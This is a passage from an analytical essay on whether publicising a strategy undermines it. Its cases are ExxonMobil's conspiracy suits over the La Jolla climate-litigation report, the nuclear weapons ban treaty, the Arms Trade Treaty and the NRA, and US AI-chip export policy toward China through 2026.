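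In the Burma case, by contrast, a federal court treated Representative Rushing's speech as evidence of his law's purpose. Rushing had sponsored the law, whereas Pawa and Frumhoff had only lobbied the officials who issued the subpoenas, so their words were weak evidence of the officials' motives. ExxonMobil therefore centered its complaint on the March press conference, where the attorneys general themselves spoke. Caproni found some hyperbole in their remarks but no vendetta.

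She also ruled that the company should have raised its claims against Healey in a Massachusetts court, where it had already challenged her demand for documents and lost. In *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Healey* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claims against Massachusetts. It found the claims against New York moot because Schneiderman's successor had closed the investigation and sued ExxonMobil for fraud. The company won the fraud suit, and the state did not appeal.

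### The Texas petition

In January 2018 ExxonMobil asked a state court in Fort Worth for permission to question Pawa and 15 California officials under oath. Seven cities and counties in California had recently sued it and other companies over rising seas. ExxonMobil wanted evidence for a possible suit claiming that the California lawsuits were an abuse of the courts, meant to suppress the Texas energy industry's speech.

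The petition refers to the La Jolla report throughout. ExxonMobil called the report a "playbook" and presented the attorneys general and the California governments as following different parts of it. The company quoted the passage about pressing the industry to support climate laws. It also quoted an unnamed participant's remark that someone whose ultimate goal was to shut down a company might still be wise to start by asking for compensation. In the report, that remark is part of advice to ask courts for remedies they are used to granting.

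ExxonMobil's best argument in the petition came from public bond documents and did not depend on the report. At least two of the local governments warned of near-certain flooding in their lawsuits but had told bond buyers that they could not predict whether sea levels would rise.

The trial judge sided with the company. In June 2020 a Texas appeals court reluctantly reversed the decision because the Californians and Pawa did not have enough contact with Texas for its courts to have jurisdiction over them. OK Energy Today's *Exxon suffers legal setback at hands of Texas Appeals court* (2020) quotes the judges as admitting to "an impulse to safeguard an industry" on which the Texan economy depends. The appeals court never decided whether there had been a conspiracy. The Supreme Court of Texas (2022) declined to hear ExxonMobil's appeal, which ended the petition after four years.

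### Which did more harm, the report or the meeting?

The report was probably more useful to ExxonMobil's lawyers. It was long, easy to find and indisputably genuine, and it named most of the speakers. It also let the company begin its conspiracy story before New York's subpoena. Without the report, the story would have had to start with the January 2016 agenda, which came two months after the subpoena and so cannot explain it.

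The meeting made for worse publicity than the published report. The report also discusses outrage, but many people in it urge restraint, and its last paragraph says that the aim is "not to demonize industry". The meeting's agenda was just a list of ways to hurt one company. The agenda's secrecy was also newsworthy, whereas a reporter could hardly have exposed a report that had been free to download since 2012.

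Secrecy gave the company's lawyers an extra argument. They asked the Texas court to allow early questioning on the grounds that witnesses had concealed evidence and might have destroyed some, citing the request that Pawa keep quiet about his briefing. In New York they pointed to the attorneys general's reluctance to release an agreement to share information confidentially. Caproni thought the request to Pawa "interesting" but not proof of bad faith, and called the agreement "mine-run", meaning ordinary. Still, both sides had to spend time arguing about the request and the agreement. Nothing in the La Jolla report, by contrast, could have supported a claim of concealment.

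ExxonMobil used the two in the same filings, so the legal costs cannot be divided between them. Caproni counted at least three lawsuits and four judges, and described the result as "a huge waste of the AGs' time and money". Private groups usually have smaller budgets than attorneys general, and nonprofits later complained about the burden of subpoenas from OpenAI.

There is less evidence that the advocates lost allies. A third attorney general, Claude Walker of the Virgin Islands, withdrew his subpoena in 2016, but ExxonMobil had already sued him over it, which is enough to explain the withdrawal. New York and Massachusetts carried on, and the California governments hired Pawa or other lawyers after both the report and the agenda were public.

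### Improper or ordinary coordination

ExxonMobil's lawyer accepted in court that states may investigate fraud. The company objected that private activists with a political goal had recruited officials who could issue subpoenas, and it cited the officials' demands as evidence. New York asked for documents going back to 1977, although the relevant time limits were six years at most, and then changed its theory of what the company had done wrong. ExxonMobil also pointed out that it had acknowledged the risks of climate change for years and supported a carbon tax. New York's defeat at trial gives the company's view some support, since the state's case was weaker than Schneiderman had made it sound.

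But a weak case can be brought in good faith. Old documents may show what a company knew when it made later statements, and investigators often change theories as they read. The advocates reply that campaigners of every kind plan lawsuits together and ask officials to enforce the law. The Los Angeles Times' *Exxon Mobil is using a bizarre Texas court rule* (2021) says that calling ExxonMobil's response "outlandish" would be charitable. The company's supporters also coordinated. Eleven states asked to file a joint brief on its side.

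The advocates have the stronger legal argument, and the courts that ruled on the conspiracy claim mostly agreed with them. The request to Pawa is harder to defend, because there was no good reason to hide the briefing if it was as ordinary as they say.

### The lawsuits before and after

Before the workshop, only a couple of American suits had sought damages from fossil-fuel producers for the effects of climate change. Kivalina filed one in 2008 and Mississippi property owners filed another after Hurricane Katrina, but both failed. After Kivalina's suit, no local or state government filed another like it until July 2017, almost five years after the report appeared. By 2026 there were "several dozen", according to E&E News' *Supreme Court accepts oil industry’s bid to quash climate lawsuits*.

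So publishing the plan did not prevent it from being carried out, but it may not have helped much either. The suits began after journalists had reported on ExxonMobil's early research and Heede had published his figures, and both would have encouraged plaintiffs even if they had not read the workshop summary.

An appeal to the US Supreme Court now threatens the suits more than the conspiracy claim does. Boulder, Colorado, and its surrounding county sued ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company, in 2018. Colorado's highest court let the case proceed in 2025, and the companies appealed, arguing that global emissions are a national matter that state law cannot reach. Fortune (2026) reports that the Trump administration supports them and warns that otherwise every locality could sue "essentially anyone in the world". In 2025 the Justice Department sued Hawaii and Michigan to stop them from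 bringing their own cases, and Hawaii filed one the next day. In September 2026 Republicans in Congress introduced bills to shield the companies, as some of the lawyers at La Jolla had feared.

None of this depends on the La Jolla report. In 2009, three years before the workshop, a federal judge dismissed Kivalina's suit, ruling that emissions were a question for Congress and the president. Two dozen energy companies had fought that suit before there was any published strategy to object to, and the sums at stake are enough to explain their resistance. At most, the report's line about pressing the industry to support new laws helps the companies portray the suits as an attempt to regulate emissions through the courts.

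The Supreme Court heard the Boulder case on October 5, 2026. The ruling could determine what happens to more than two dozen similar claims, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026). The justices seemed divided, according to ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026), and Mondaq expects a decision before July 2027. The justices also asked whether the Court has jurisdiction at this stage, so they could send the case back without settling the main question. Justice Samuel Alito is not taking part. If the other eight split evenly, the Colorado decision will stand and Boulder can seek the companies' internal documents, the first step in the La Jolla plan.

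## Arms control: the nuclear ban treaty and the Arms Trade Treaty

Campaigners against nuclear weapons also published their strategy years before they could carry it out, but unlike the lawyers at La Jolla, they aimed it mainly at foreign governments. They wanted countries without nuclear weapons to outlaw them by treaty, and expected this to put pressure on the countries that had them. The sponsors of the Arms Trade Treaty, by contrast, said repeatedly that it would not affect private gun ownership in any country, but the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun lobby, still fought it as a threat to that ownership.

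### A ban without the nuclear powers

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) recognises five nuclear-armed states and obliges its members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but sets no deadline. By about 2010 many campaigners had given up waiting for the five to take the lead, including Article 36, a small British group whose founders had worked on the 2008 ban on cluster bombs. In February 2013 the group argued for a treaty that would help "delegitimise nuclear weapons within those countries", meaning the nuclear-armed ones, and so publicly named foreign countries as a target (Article 36, 2013).

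The fullest explanation came that October, in Article 36's *Banning nuclear weapons without the nuclear armed states* (2013). It lists five ways in which a ban could affect governments that refused to join:

1. **Legal clarity.** Treaties already prohibited chemical and biological weapons. Once a third treaty covered nuclear weapons, governments outside it would have to keep explaining why.
2. **Stigma.** Keeping the weapons would cost a government more politically, and acquiring them would bring less prestige. Chemical weapons were the example: everyone fighting in Syria denied having used them.
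3. **Money.** Members would restrict investment in the companies that make the weapons. Campaigners had counted 298 financial institutions with money in 27 such companies, and many of the institutions were in countries without nuclear weapons.
4. **Military cooperation.** Nuclear-armed states could not move the weapons through members' territory or ports, and joint exercises would become more difficult.
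5. **Community.** Regular meetings would bring together governments and campaigners committed to abolition.

The group expected pressure to build over time on nuclear-armed states and on allies that rely on their weapons. It did not expect the nuclear-armed states to change their policies immediately.

The model was the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which Canada and other governments negotiated in about a year without the United States, Russia or China. Most countries joined, and legal exports of mines almost ceased. The United States never joined, but for decades it used almost no mines. Article 36 cites a study of the landmine ban in a footnote to support its claim that strict treaties can create widely respected norms even when some countries stay out.

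Landmines were an easier target, because armies could replace them and no country relied on them as its ultimate defence. The stigma against landmines has also weakened as countries have felt threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the danger from Russia.

Article 36's *A Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons* (2014) took a gentler tone, advising that the treaty "should not be seen as antagonistic towards nuclear-armed states". But it also predicted pressure on military cooperation involving nuclear weapons, so the reassurance was unlikely to persuade a defence ministry.

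These campaigners could not realistically keep quiet, because stigma consists largely of public condemnation. Their plan could work only if governments and voters in nuclear-armed countries heard that most of the world considered the weapons unacceptable. A carbon charge costs an airline the same whatever officials say about it, so the rule's burden can usually be separated from its sponsors' words. That separation is hard to make for the ban treaty, except for its practical effects on ports, bases and exercises.

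### The American paper of October 2016

The nuclear-armed states were resisting well before there was a treaty to vote on. The five recognised by the NPT jointly stayed away from a conference in Oslo in March 2013 on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. At a later conference, in December 2014, Austria pledged to work to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" the weapons, and more than 120 governments eventually endorsed the pledge. By then, the aim of stigmatizing the weapons, which had appeared in campaigners' pamphlets, was also part of diplomacy.

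In August 2016 a UN working group recommended negotiating a ban on nuclear weapons and listed provisions that a treaty might contain. On October 17, ten days before a General Assembly committee voted on whether to start negotiations, American officials sent the other NATO members a paper urging them to vote no, and "not to merely abstain". They also asked allies to stay out of any negotiations. In *US pressured NATO states to vote no to a ban* (2016), the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the main coalition behind the ban, quotes the American paper's main objection, that efforts to ban the weapons or delegitimise nuclear deterrence were "fundamentally at odds" with NATO's basic policies.

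The paper dealt most directly with the second and fourth claims on Article 36's list. American officials treated damage to the legitimacy of deterrence and disruption of military cooperation as real dangers of a ban. According to Arms Control Law's *U.S. Pressured NATO States to Vote No to the Ban Treaty* (2016), a blog post by the law professor Dan Joyner, they went through the working group's suggested provisions. A reader's comment on the post quotes their warning that such a treaty "could impact non-parties as well as parties", possibly even before it entered into force. This warning comes close to conceding what campaigners had been arguing since 2013.

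Campaigners, meanwhile, were telling NATO governments that a ban's practical effects would be limited. In *NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016), the Dutch peace group PAX replied to objections by pointing out that the working group's list was not a draft treaty and that treaty members could still belong to military alliances. This was compatible with what Article 36 had written, since a country can take part in an alliance's conventional operations without helping with its nuclear ones. But PAX played down an effect that the earlier papers had advertised.

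The committee approved negotiations by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. Every NATO member voted no except the Netherlands, which abstained after its parliament told the government to support a ban process. Among the nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted no, China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea voted yes. We would expect more unity among them if being named as a target had been the main provocation. The American paper suggests a more specific worry about allies, and China, India and Pakistan do not protect allies with nuclear weapons.

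An older dispute supports this. In 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by an American warship because the United States would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons. The prime minister, David Lange, insisted that the policy was "not for export", meaning that he was not trying to spread it to other countries. The United States suspended its security commitments to New Zealand the next year anyway. American officials were worried that other allies would adopt similar policies.

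### From boycott to review conference

When negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons opened in March 2017, the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, protested outside the hall with representatives of about 20 allies. None of the nuclear-armed states took part, and George Perkovich noted in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that many American allies stayed away too. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend. On July 7 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against it and Singapore abstaining.

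The adopted text bans members from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, from hosting another country's weapons, and from assisting with any of this. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* does not list transit or investment among the prohibitions. Article 36 had wanted to restrict both, and some members interpret the ban on assistance as covering them. The ban on hosting is clearer. Any European country with American nuclear bombs on its territory would have to send them back if it joined.

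According to Chatham House (2021), a British think tank, the nuclear ban treaty received its fiftieth ratification on October 24, 2020, and entered into force on January 22, 2021. NATO's members had remained united against it. Several countries that cooperate with NATO joined the treaty, but others declined, often because they feared that joining would harm that cooperation. Sweden voted for the text in 2017 but decided in 2019 not to sign.

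The nuclear ban treaty had 75 full members and another 26 signatories, together a majority of the world's countries, when its first review conference opened on November 30, 2026, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states were missing, as were the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American protection, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). Ratification has also been slow. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) finds that the treaty fell behind the NPT and the main agreements on biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear tests about three and a half years after opening for signature.

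The conference ended on December 4 with a declaration attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Members also said they were alarmed that governments were relying more on deterrence and modernizing their arsenals. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired in February without a successor. There has been some divestment. The largest Dutch pension fund, ABP, decided in 2018 to sell its investments in makers of nuclear weapons. But after nearly six years in force, the treaty has not visibly moved any nuclear-armed government towards disarmament.

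### Was the opposition a compliment?

ICAN took the American paper as proof that the treaty mattered. American officials had been saying that a ban without the nuclear-armed states would be meaningless, but in the paper they privately warned allies about its military consequences. The leak embarrassed them, much as the leak of the 2016 agenda had embarrassed the climate campaigners, and gave ICAN evidence it could not have produced itself.

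The inference is partly sound, since the United States would hardly have lobbied so hard against a treaty it expected to have no effect. But the effect it feared was on NATO, which is different from disarmament. Shortly before the negotiations, a critic writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2017) argued that the main way for a ban to achieve anything of substance was to "throw grit into the bearings of U.S. extended deterrence", the American promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons. For example, the treaty might increase pressure on European governments to remove American bombs while making it harder for NATO to respond together to Russian threats. Article 36 largely agreed with this critic about how the treaty would work but disagreed about whether that was desirable.

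The critics also had a point that the pressure would fall unevenly, because campaigners can lobby a parliament in The Hague or Berlin but not in Pyongyang. Christopher Ford, a White House official, complained in a 2017 speech at the Carnegie Endowment that the ban treated the United States and its allies as equivalent to nuclear-armed states that wanted to upend the global order, and said it might make disarmament less likely than ever. NATO argued that the ban ignored North Korea's weapons and risked undermining the NPT. Supporters replied that the NPT itself requires disarmament talks. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, quoted in Exchange Monitor's *U.S.: Nuke Ban Could Undermine NPT*, thought a ban would serve the NPT's ultimate goal by further delegitimizing nuclear weapons.

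The opposition shows that governments found the mechanism plausible where it affected their alliances, but not that publishing the mechanism created the opposition. The American paper was a response to the working group's proposals, and a lawyer could have worked out how those proposals would affect bases and ports without reading anything by Article 36. Campaigners did lose the chance to present the treaty to NATO members as purely symbolic, but those governments were unlikely to believe that anyway.

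### Arguments against the ban in two countries

Governments also argued against the treaty to their own citizens, and Herzog, Baron and Gibbons tested how well that worked. Their American study, *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022), asked 1,219 people whether the United States should join. Some answered without reading any criticism of the treaty. Others first read one of three official arguments: that the ban endangered security, that it was a weak institution with poor verification, or that it undermined the norms of the NPT. Another group instead read about other people's opinions.

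Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis, found no coding errors that undermined it, and split the results by gender. The table shows the percentage-point change in support for joining, compared with people who read no criticism.

| What people read | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security argument | −17.0 | −7.5 | −27.6 |
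| Weak-institution argument | −19.1 | −17.1 | −21.9 |
| NPT norms argument | −8.4 | +2.9 | −20.0 |
| Group cue | −10.4 | −4.2 | −17.6 |

Among people who read no criticism of the nuclear ban treaty, 72 percent of women and 58 percent of men supported joining it. The security and weak-institution arguments each seem to have pushed overall support below half. The smaller effects are less certain because the standard errors are between 4 and 5 points, and the apparent rise in support among men who read the norms argument could easily be chance. None of the messages changed people's underlying opposition to nuclear weapons much, so the official arguments mainly reduced support for this treaty.

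Support for the treaty held up better in Japan. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty*, surveyed 1,333 people. Among those who read no criticism, 75 percent wanted Japan to join and 18 percent were opposed. Others read versions of the same three official arguments, or a false claim, corrected afterwards, that 74 percent of people who had answered like them opposed the treaty. Support stayed between 72 and 75 percent in every group. With about 270 people in each group, the survey could have missed a change of a few points, but not one as large as the biggest American drops.

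The survey's timing may have raised support in Japan. It ran from August 9 to 12, 2019, starting on the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, and support was lower, at 66 percent, in a poll by the broadcaster NHK the same year. Even so, the difference between the countries is large, and Japan's history is an obvious explanation.

Neither experiment tested the campaigners' strategy. Participants did not read that the ban was meant to stigmatize their country's weapons or put pressure on its government, so the results don't show whether disclosing that aim would have reduced support. The experiments do show what can happen after officials decide to fight a treaty openly. American officials had arguments that persuaded voters. Japanese officials apparently lacked such arguments but have still kept Japan out of the treaty.

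### A treaty that disclaimed gun control

The Arms Trade Treaty regulates international transfers of conventional weapons, from battle tanks down to rifles. A government must refuse an export that would break a UN arms embargo, or that it knows would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other exports, it must assess the risk of serious abuses and refuse if that risk is overriding. Belgium would have to make this assessment if a Belgian factory wanted to sell 5,000 rifles to a foreign police force that had been shooting demonstrators. The treaty does not apply when a shop in Tennessee sells an American-made rifle to a local customer, because nothing is being exported.

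Diplomats tried to make this plain early on. In the 2009 resolution that scheduled the negotiations, the General Assembly acknowledged countries' right to regulate arms ownership at home, including through "national constitutional protections on private ownership", a phrase obviously written with the American Second Amendment in mind. The preamble to the final treaty reaffirms each country's right to regulate arms "exclusively within its territory" and recognises lawful ownership for sport and recreation. The Obama administration also said it would reject any text that restricted Americans' gun rights.

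The NRA was unconvinced, and its leader, Wayne LaPierre, told the negotiators in New York in July 2012 that it would oppose any treaty covering civilian firearms and that the only solution was to exclude them completely. Many African and Latin American governments wanted small arms included because most killings in their countries were committed with them, and a rifle sold as a civilian weapon can end up in a war.

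The final text of the Arms Trade Treaty encourages, but does not require, importing countries to keep records of the weapons they receive, including the "end users, as appropriate". Governments must keep any records they make for at least ten years. The NRA warned that this could become a register of Americans who owned foreign-made guns. But the end user could be the importing company, and a 1986 US law forbids a federal register of gun owners. The American Bar Association's human rights centre reviewed a draft in early 2013 and found it compatible with the Second Amendment.

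Campaigners' own statements also gave the suspicion some basis. The International Action Network on Small Arms, one of the groups that launched the campaign for the treaty in 2003, openly favoured stricter domestic gun laws. Its director, Rebecca Peters, defended them in a public debate with LaPierre in London in 2004. An opponent who had heard Peters could reasonably wonder whether the treaty was a first step towards such laws, much as developing countries had wondered about Clinton's working group on labour. Clinton confirmed their suspicion, but no government sponsoring the arms treaty confirmed the NRA's.

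American resistance began before both the treaty and the debate. In 2001 John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, told a UN conference on small arms that the United States would not accept any measure that infringed the right to bear arms. In 2006 the United States cast the only vote against starting work on an arms trade treaty. Obama reversed that position in 2009, on the condition that negotiators decide by consensus.

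### The Senate and the withdrawn signature

The July 2012 conference failed when the United States asked for more time and Russia and others followed. The day before, 51 senators had written to Obama threatening to oppose a treaty that restricted gun rights, and a presidential election was less than four months away. Disappointed campaigners accused Obama of giving in to the gun lobby. The timing makes the accusation plausible, though the administration said it needed longer to work on the text.

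A second conference met in March 2013. On March 23, before it had finished, the Senate voted 53 to 46 for a budget amendment by James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, that called for upholding the Second Amendment and keeping the United States out of the treaty. The amendment had no legal force, because it was attached to a budget resolution, which could not become law. But the vote showed that ratification was hopeless, since approving a treaty takes two-thirds of the senators voting. All eight Democrats who voted with the Republicans came from states that Obama had lost the previous November, and the treaty did not yet have a final text. This suggests that the politics of guns mattered more to them than the treaty's exact wording.

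Iran, North Korea and Syria then blocked consensus at the conference. All three had reason to expect exporters would use the treaty against them. The treaty's supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it on April 2 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The United States voted in favour. Secretary of State John Kerry signed it in September, saying it would not diminish anyone's freedom. Within weeks, 50 senators had written to Obama opposing ratification. Obama did not send it to the Senate until December 2016, and the Senate never voted on it.

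President Trump announced at the NRA's convention in Indianapolis on April 26, 2019, that the United States would end its participation in the Arms Trade Treaty. On stage, he signed a request for the Senate to return the treaty and promised to protect the Second Amendment from foreign bureaucrats. In July the United States told the UN that it did not intend to join. The White House also gave two reasons unrelated to gun owners, that Russia and China were outside the treaty at the time and that members would soon be able to amend it. The first was a serious argument about trade, but the second was weaker because an amendment binds only the countries that accept it.

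Withdrawing changed little in practice. The United States had never ratified the treaty, its own export laws remained in force, and no American gun owner gained or lost a right. Trump's choice to announce the decision to the NRA is the best evidence of its purpose. Opposing the treaty gave the NRA a foreign threat to rally its members against and gave politicians an easy way to please those members. The NRA had that incentive to oppose the treaty whatever it said about domestic gun ownership.

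The Arms Trade Treaty entered into force in December 2014, and China joined in 2020, but the treaty has never bound the United States, the world's largest arms exporter.

The disclaimers were probably still worth writing. They helped the Obama administration justify voting for the treaty and signing it, and the NRA would have had a better case without them. But they were in the preamble and did not exempt any weapon, whereas LaPierre had demanded that the treaty leave out civilian firearms altogether. Negotiators never tried that, so it is unclear whether a binding exemption would have satisfied the NRA or whether it would have objected to another clause instead.

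## Chip exports: American officials state their aims and China responds

Unlike the two arms treaties, which governments had to sign, export restrictions don't require another country's agreement. The United States has used them since 2022 to slow China's progress in artificial intelligence. In July 2025 it also ended a three-month halt in sales of a weaker chip, hoping to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which could work only if China bought the chips. Senior American officials publicly explained the aims of both policies, but only the explanation for the sales gave China a reason to refuse something the United States wanted it to accept.

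### AI chips and export licences

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of fairly simple arithmetic. An AI chip does thousands of these calculations at once, and developers link thousands of chips together to train a single model. Running the finished model (inference) also takes many chips, but weaker ones are often enough. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the most popular AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Most developers also use Nvidia's software, so switching to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting their programs.

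The US Commerce Department controls exports by requiring licences, which it can refuse. On October 7, 2022, it announced controls that restricted China's access to high-end chips, supercomputers and the means to make its own advanced chips. The controls also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology. *A Seismic Shift*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls them the most expansive export controls in decades.

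Nvidia responded by designing less powerful chips for China that stayed within the limits. After the department tightened the limits in October 2023, the company produced the H20, which had plenty of memory but much less computing power than its best chips.

### Sullivan's speech

Three weeks before the 2022 controls, President Biden's national security adviser described the thinking behind them at a technology conference. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He argued that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some basic technologies, including the best processors and memory chips. He added that the restrictions on Russia had shown that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" and weaken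 them on the battlefield over time. He did not name China in his remarks on export controls, but nearly all listeners must have understood that he meant it.

Chinese officials were objecting to American chip policy more than two weeks before Sullivan's speech. On August 31, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell its two most powerful AI chips to China. The next day, the Chinese foreign ministry accused the United States of attempting a "tech blockade". The speech did not surprise American specialists either. William Reinsch had predicted the policy shift several weeks earlier. A few days after the speech, he wrote in CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag* that it was the most explicit statement of the shift so far. He worried that American companies would lose sales and that allies might not join in.

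Chinese officials do not seem to have responded publicly to the speech before the controls came out. Within a day of the controls' release, the foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing them to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony". China filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization in December. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying from the American memory-chip maker Micron, and restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

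Chinese state media did cite the speech later. China Daily's October 25 editorial, *Banning tech exports to China counterproductive* (2022), repeated Sullivan's view that technology would define the century's geopolitics and his list of the three most important kinds. But the editorial was prompted by a Bloomberg report that the United States might extend its export bans to quantum computing and more areas of AI.

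Sullivan's phrase about the lead also reached Chinese readers through American research. *美国政府 2022 年至 2024 年的芯片出口管制*, published by an institute at Peking University, contains a translation of a paper by two CSIS researchers, Harithas and Schumacher. It opens with the phrase and presents export controls as the first step towards that lead. The Chinese editor's introduction describes the controls as an attempt to throttle China's momentum in AI. This is harsher than Sullivan's description, but the original paper also describes the 2022 controls as meant to strangle China's ambitions in the field.

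Chinese scholars have mostly written about how to cope with the controls. Han and Xiong (2024) studied CSIS reports to work out where American policy was heading, and recommended more innovation at home, early warning of new restrictions and cooperation with other countries. Another paper, *技术权力视角下美国对华技术竞争及中国应对*, advises better relations with America's allies, closer ties with developing countries and continued openness to talks with Washington. This advice would make sense even if Sullivan had never given the speech.

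The speech probably confirmed what Chinese officials already believed and may have helped them argue for spending more on domestic chips. But the controls were blunt enough to do that without the speech. Sheehan (2022) judged in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* that the rules were meant to "fatally undermine" China's ability to manufacture chips.

### Lutnick's explanation

In April 2025 the Trump administration halted H20 sales by requiring a licence, and in July it reversed the decision. On July 15, the day after Nvidia announced that sales would resume, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the licences, explained the reversal on CNBC.

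*Lutnick* (Rabello, 2025) quotes Lutnick as saying the United States wanted to sell China enough chips that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. He also said China would not get America's best, second-best or third-best chips, adding, "I think fourth best is where we've come out". OODA Loop's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* gives almost the same words and reports that he followed the remark about addiction with "And that's the thinking", which clearly presents dependence as the purpose of the sales.

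Each step of the theory of change depended on Chinese customers. They would buy Nvidia's chips as long as those were a little better than anything China could make, and their developers would keep writing programs for them. Chinese chipmakers would then have fewer customers and less money to improve their products. But the Chinese government was trying to build up those chipmakers and could discourage companies from buying American chips, and Lutnick's remarks on television had given it a reason to do so.

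This case may be the closest available test of whether publicity can damage a policy. In most of the earlier cases, a rule harmed its foreign target, so the target had a reason to resist regardless of what anyone said. The July decision removed a restriction, which allowed Chinese companies to buy a chip they had wanted in April but didn't require them to. If China turned the offer down, one possible reason was the aim American officials had stated, since the decision placed no new burden on China.

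Lutnick's wording also made the offer harder for China to accept. In the nineteenth century, Britain fought China to keep selling it opium, and Chinese schools still teach the defeat as the start of a century of humiliation. But Lutnick was speaking to an American audience, including members of Congress who thought the chips would help the Chinese military, and he said "fourth best" to reassure them. Clinton had made a similar mistake in his Seattle interview.

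### What Chinese regulators did

In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry had been discouraging companies from buying the H20. According to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, the agencies found Lutnick's statements "insulting" and stepped up an existing campaign for Chinese-made chips. Il Sole 24 Ore's *China against Nvidia's Ai chips after Lutnick's 'offensive' statements* goes further and says the remarks prompted the decision. OODA Loop, like Engadget, describes a campaign that had run for several years before intensifying.

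All three articles summarise the same report, so they are one piece of evidence about what officials privately thought. The account in which the remarks intensified an existing campaign is more plausible, because Bloomberg had reported in September 2024, ten months before the interview, that regulators were advising Chinese companies against the H20.

That earlier advice had not worked well. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025, and about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October, after the interview and the new round of discouragement. The first figure is unusually high, probably because companies expected the United States to cut them off and rushed to buy. Even so, Chinese policy clearly became much more effective over the summer, and the remark is one of several possible explanations.

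### Other reasons to refuse the H20

Chinese authorities publicly emphasised security. On July 31, sixteen days after the interview, the internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. It was concerned that someone could track the chips or turn them off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature. The worry had some basis, because American legislators had introduced a bill in May to require location tracking in exported AI chips. Here too, Chinese officials were reacting to a public American statement, though it was a proposed rule rather than a boast.

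On August 10 a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster called the H20 unsafe, technologically backward and bad for the environment, according to The Daily Star's *China's Nvidia pushback is only just beginning*. So many complaints at once suggest that the authorities had already decided to discourage purchases and were collecting arguments. Calling the chip backward echoes the "fourth best" remark, but its public specifications already showed that it was not advanced.

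Support for domestic chipmakers is the oldest explanation. Huawei and other Chinese companies needed customers, and American controls, including the three-month halt in H20 sales, had shown how quickly foreign supplies could stop. A Chinese official who cared only about self-reliance would have wanted companies to buy less from Nvidia even if Lutnick had described the sales as a gesture of friendship.

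China may also have turned down the H20 to strengthen its bargaining position. Lutnick said that the H20 sales were tied to a deal on rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China, according to Newsio. If Chinese officials seemed eager for the chips, the United States could ask for more in return. The *Financial Times* reported that August that China wanted a different concession, looser controls on the high-bandwidth memory that its own companies needed to make AI chips. Turning down the H20 was consistent with asking for that instead. Nvidia had meanwhile agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales, so Chinese buyers would have contributed to the American budget.

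Lutnick's remark best fits the timing of China's response, though the longer history is more consistent with a push for self-reliance. Most likely, his words helped officials who already wanted to restrict the H20 win the argument sooner, and made it awkward for anyone in Beijing to defend the purchases. Without the *Financial Times* report, it would be hard to separate his influence from the effects of the security dispute or the trade talks.

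### The H200 in 2026

In late 2025 President Trump then agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's computing power. The Commerce Department began considering applications one by one in January 2026, and by May it had approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

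In July Chinese officials again restricted purchases, reportedly telling several large companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should give priority to Chinese chips for inference. The total might be less than 200,000. The first chips were arriving by August, but most of those the US had licensed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

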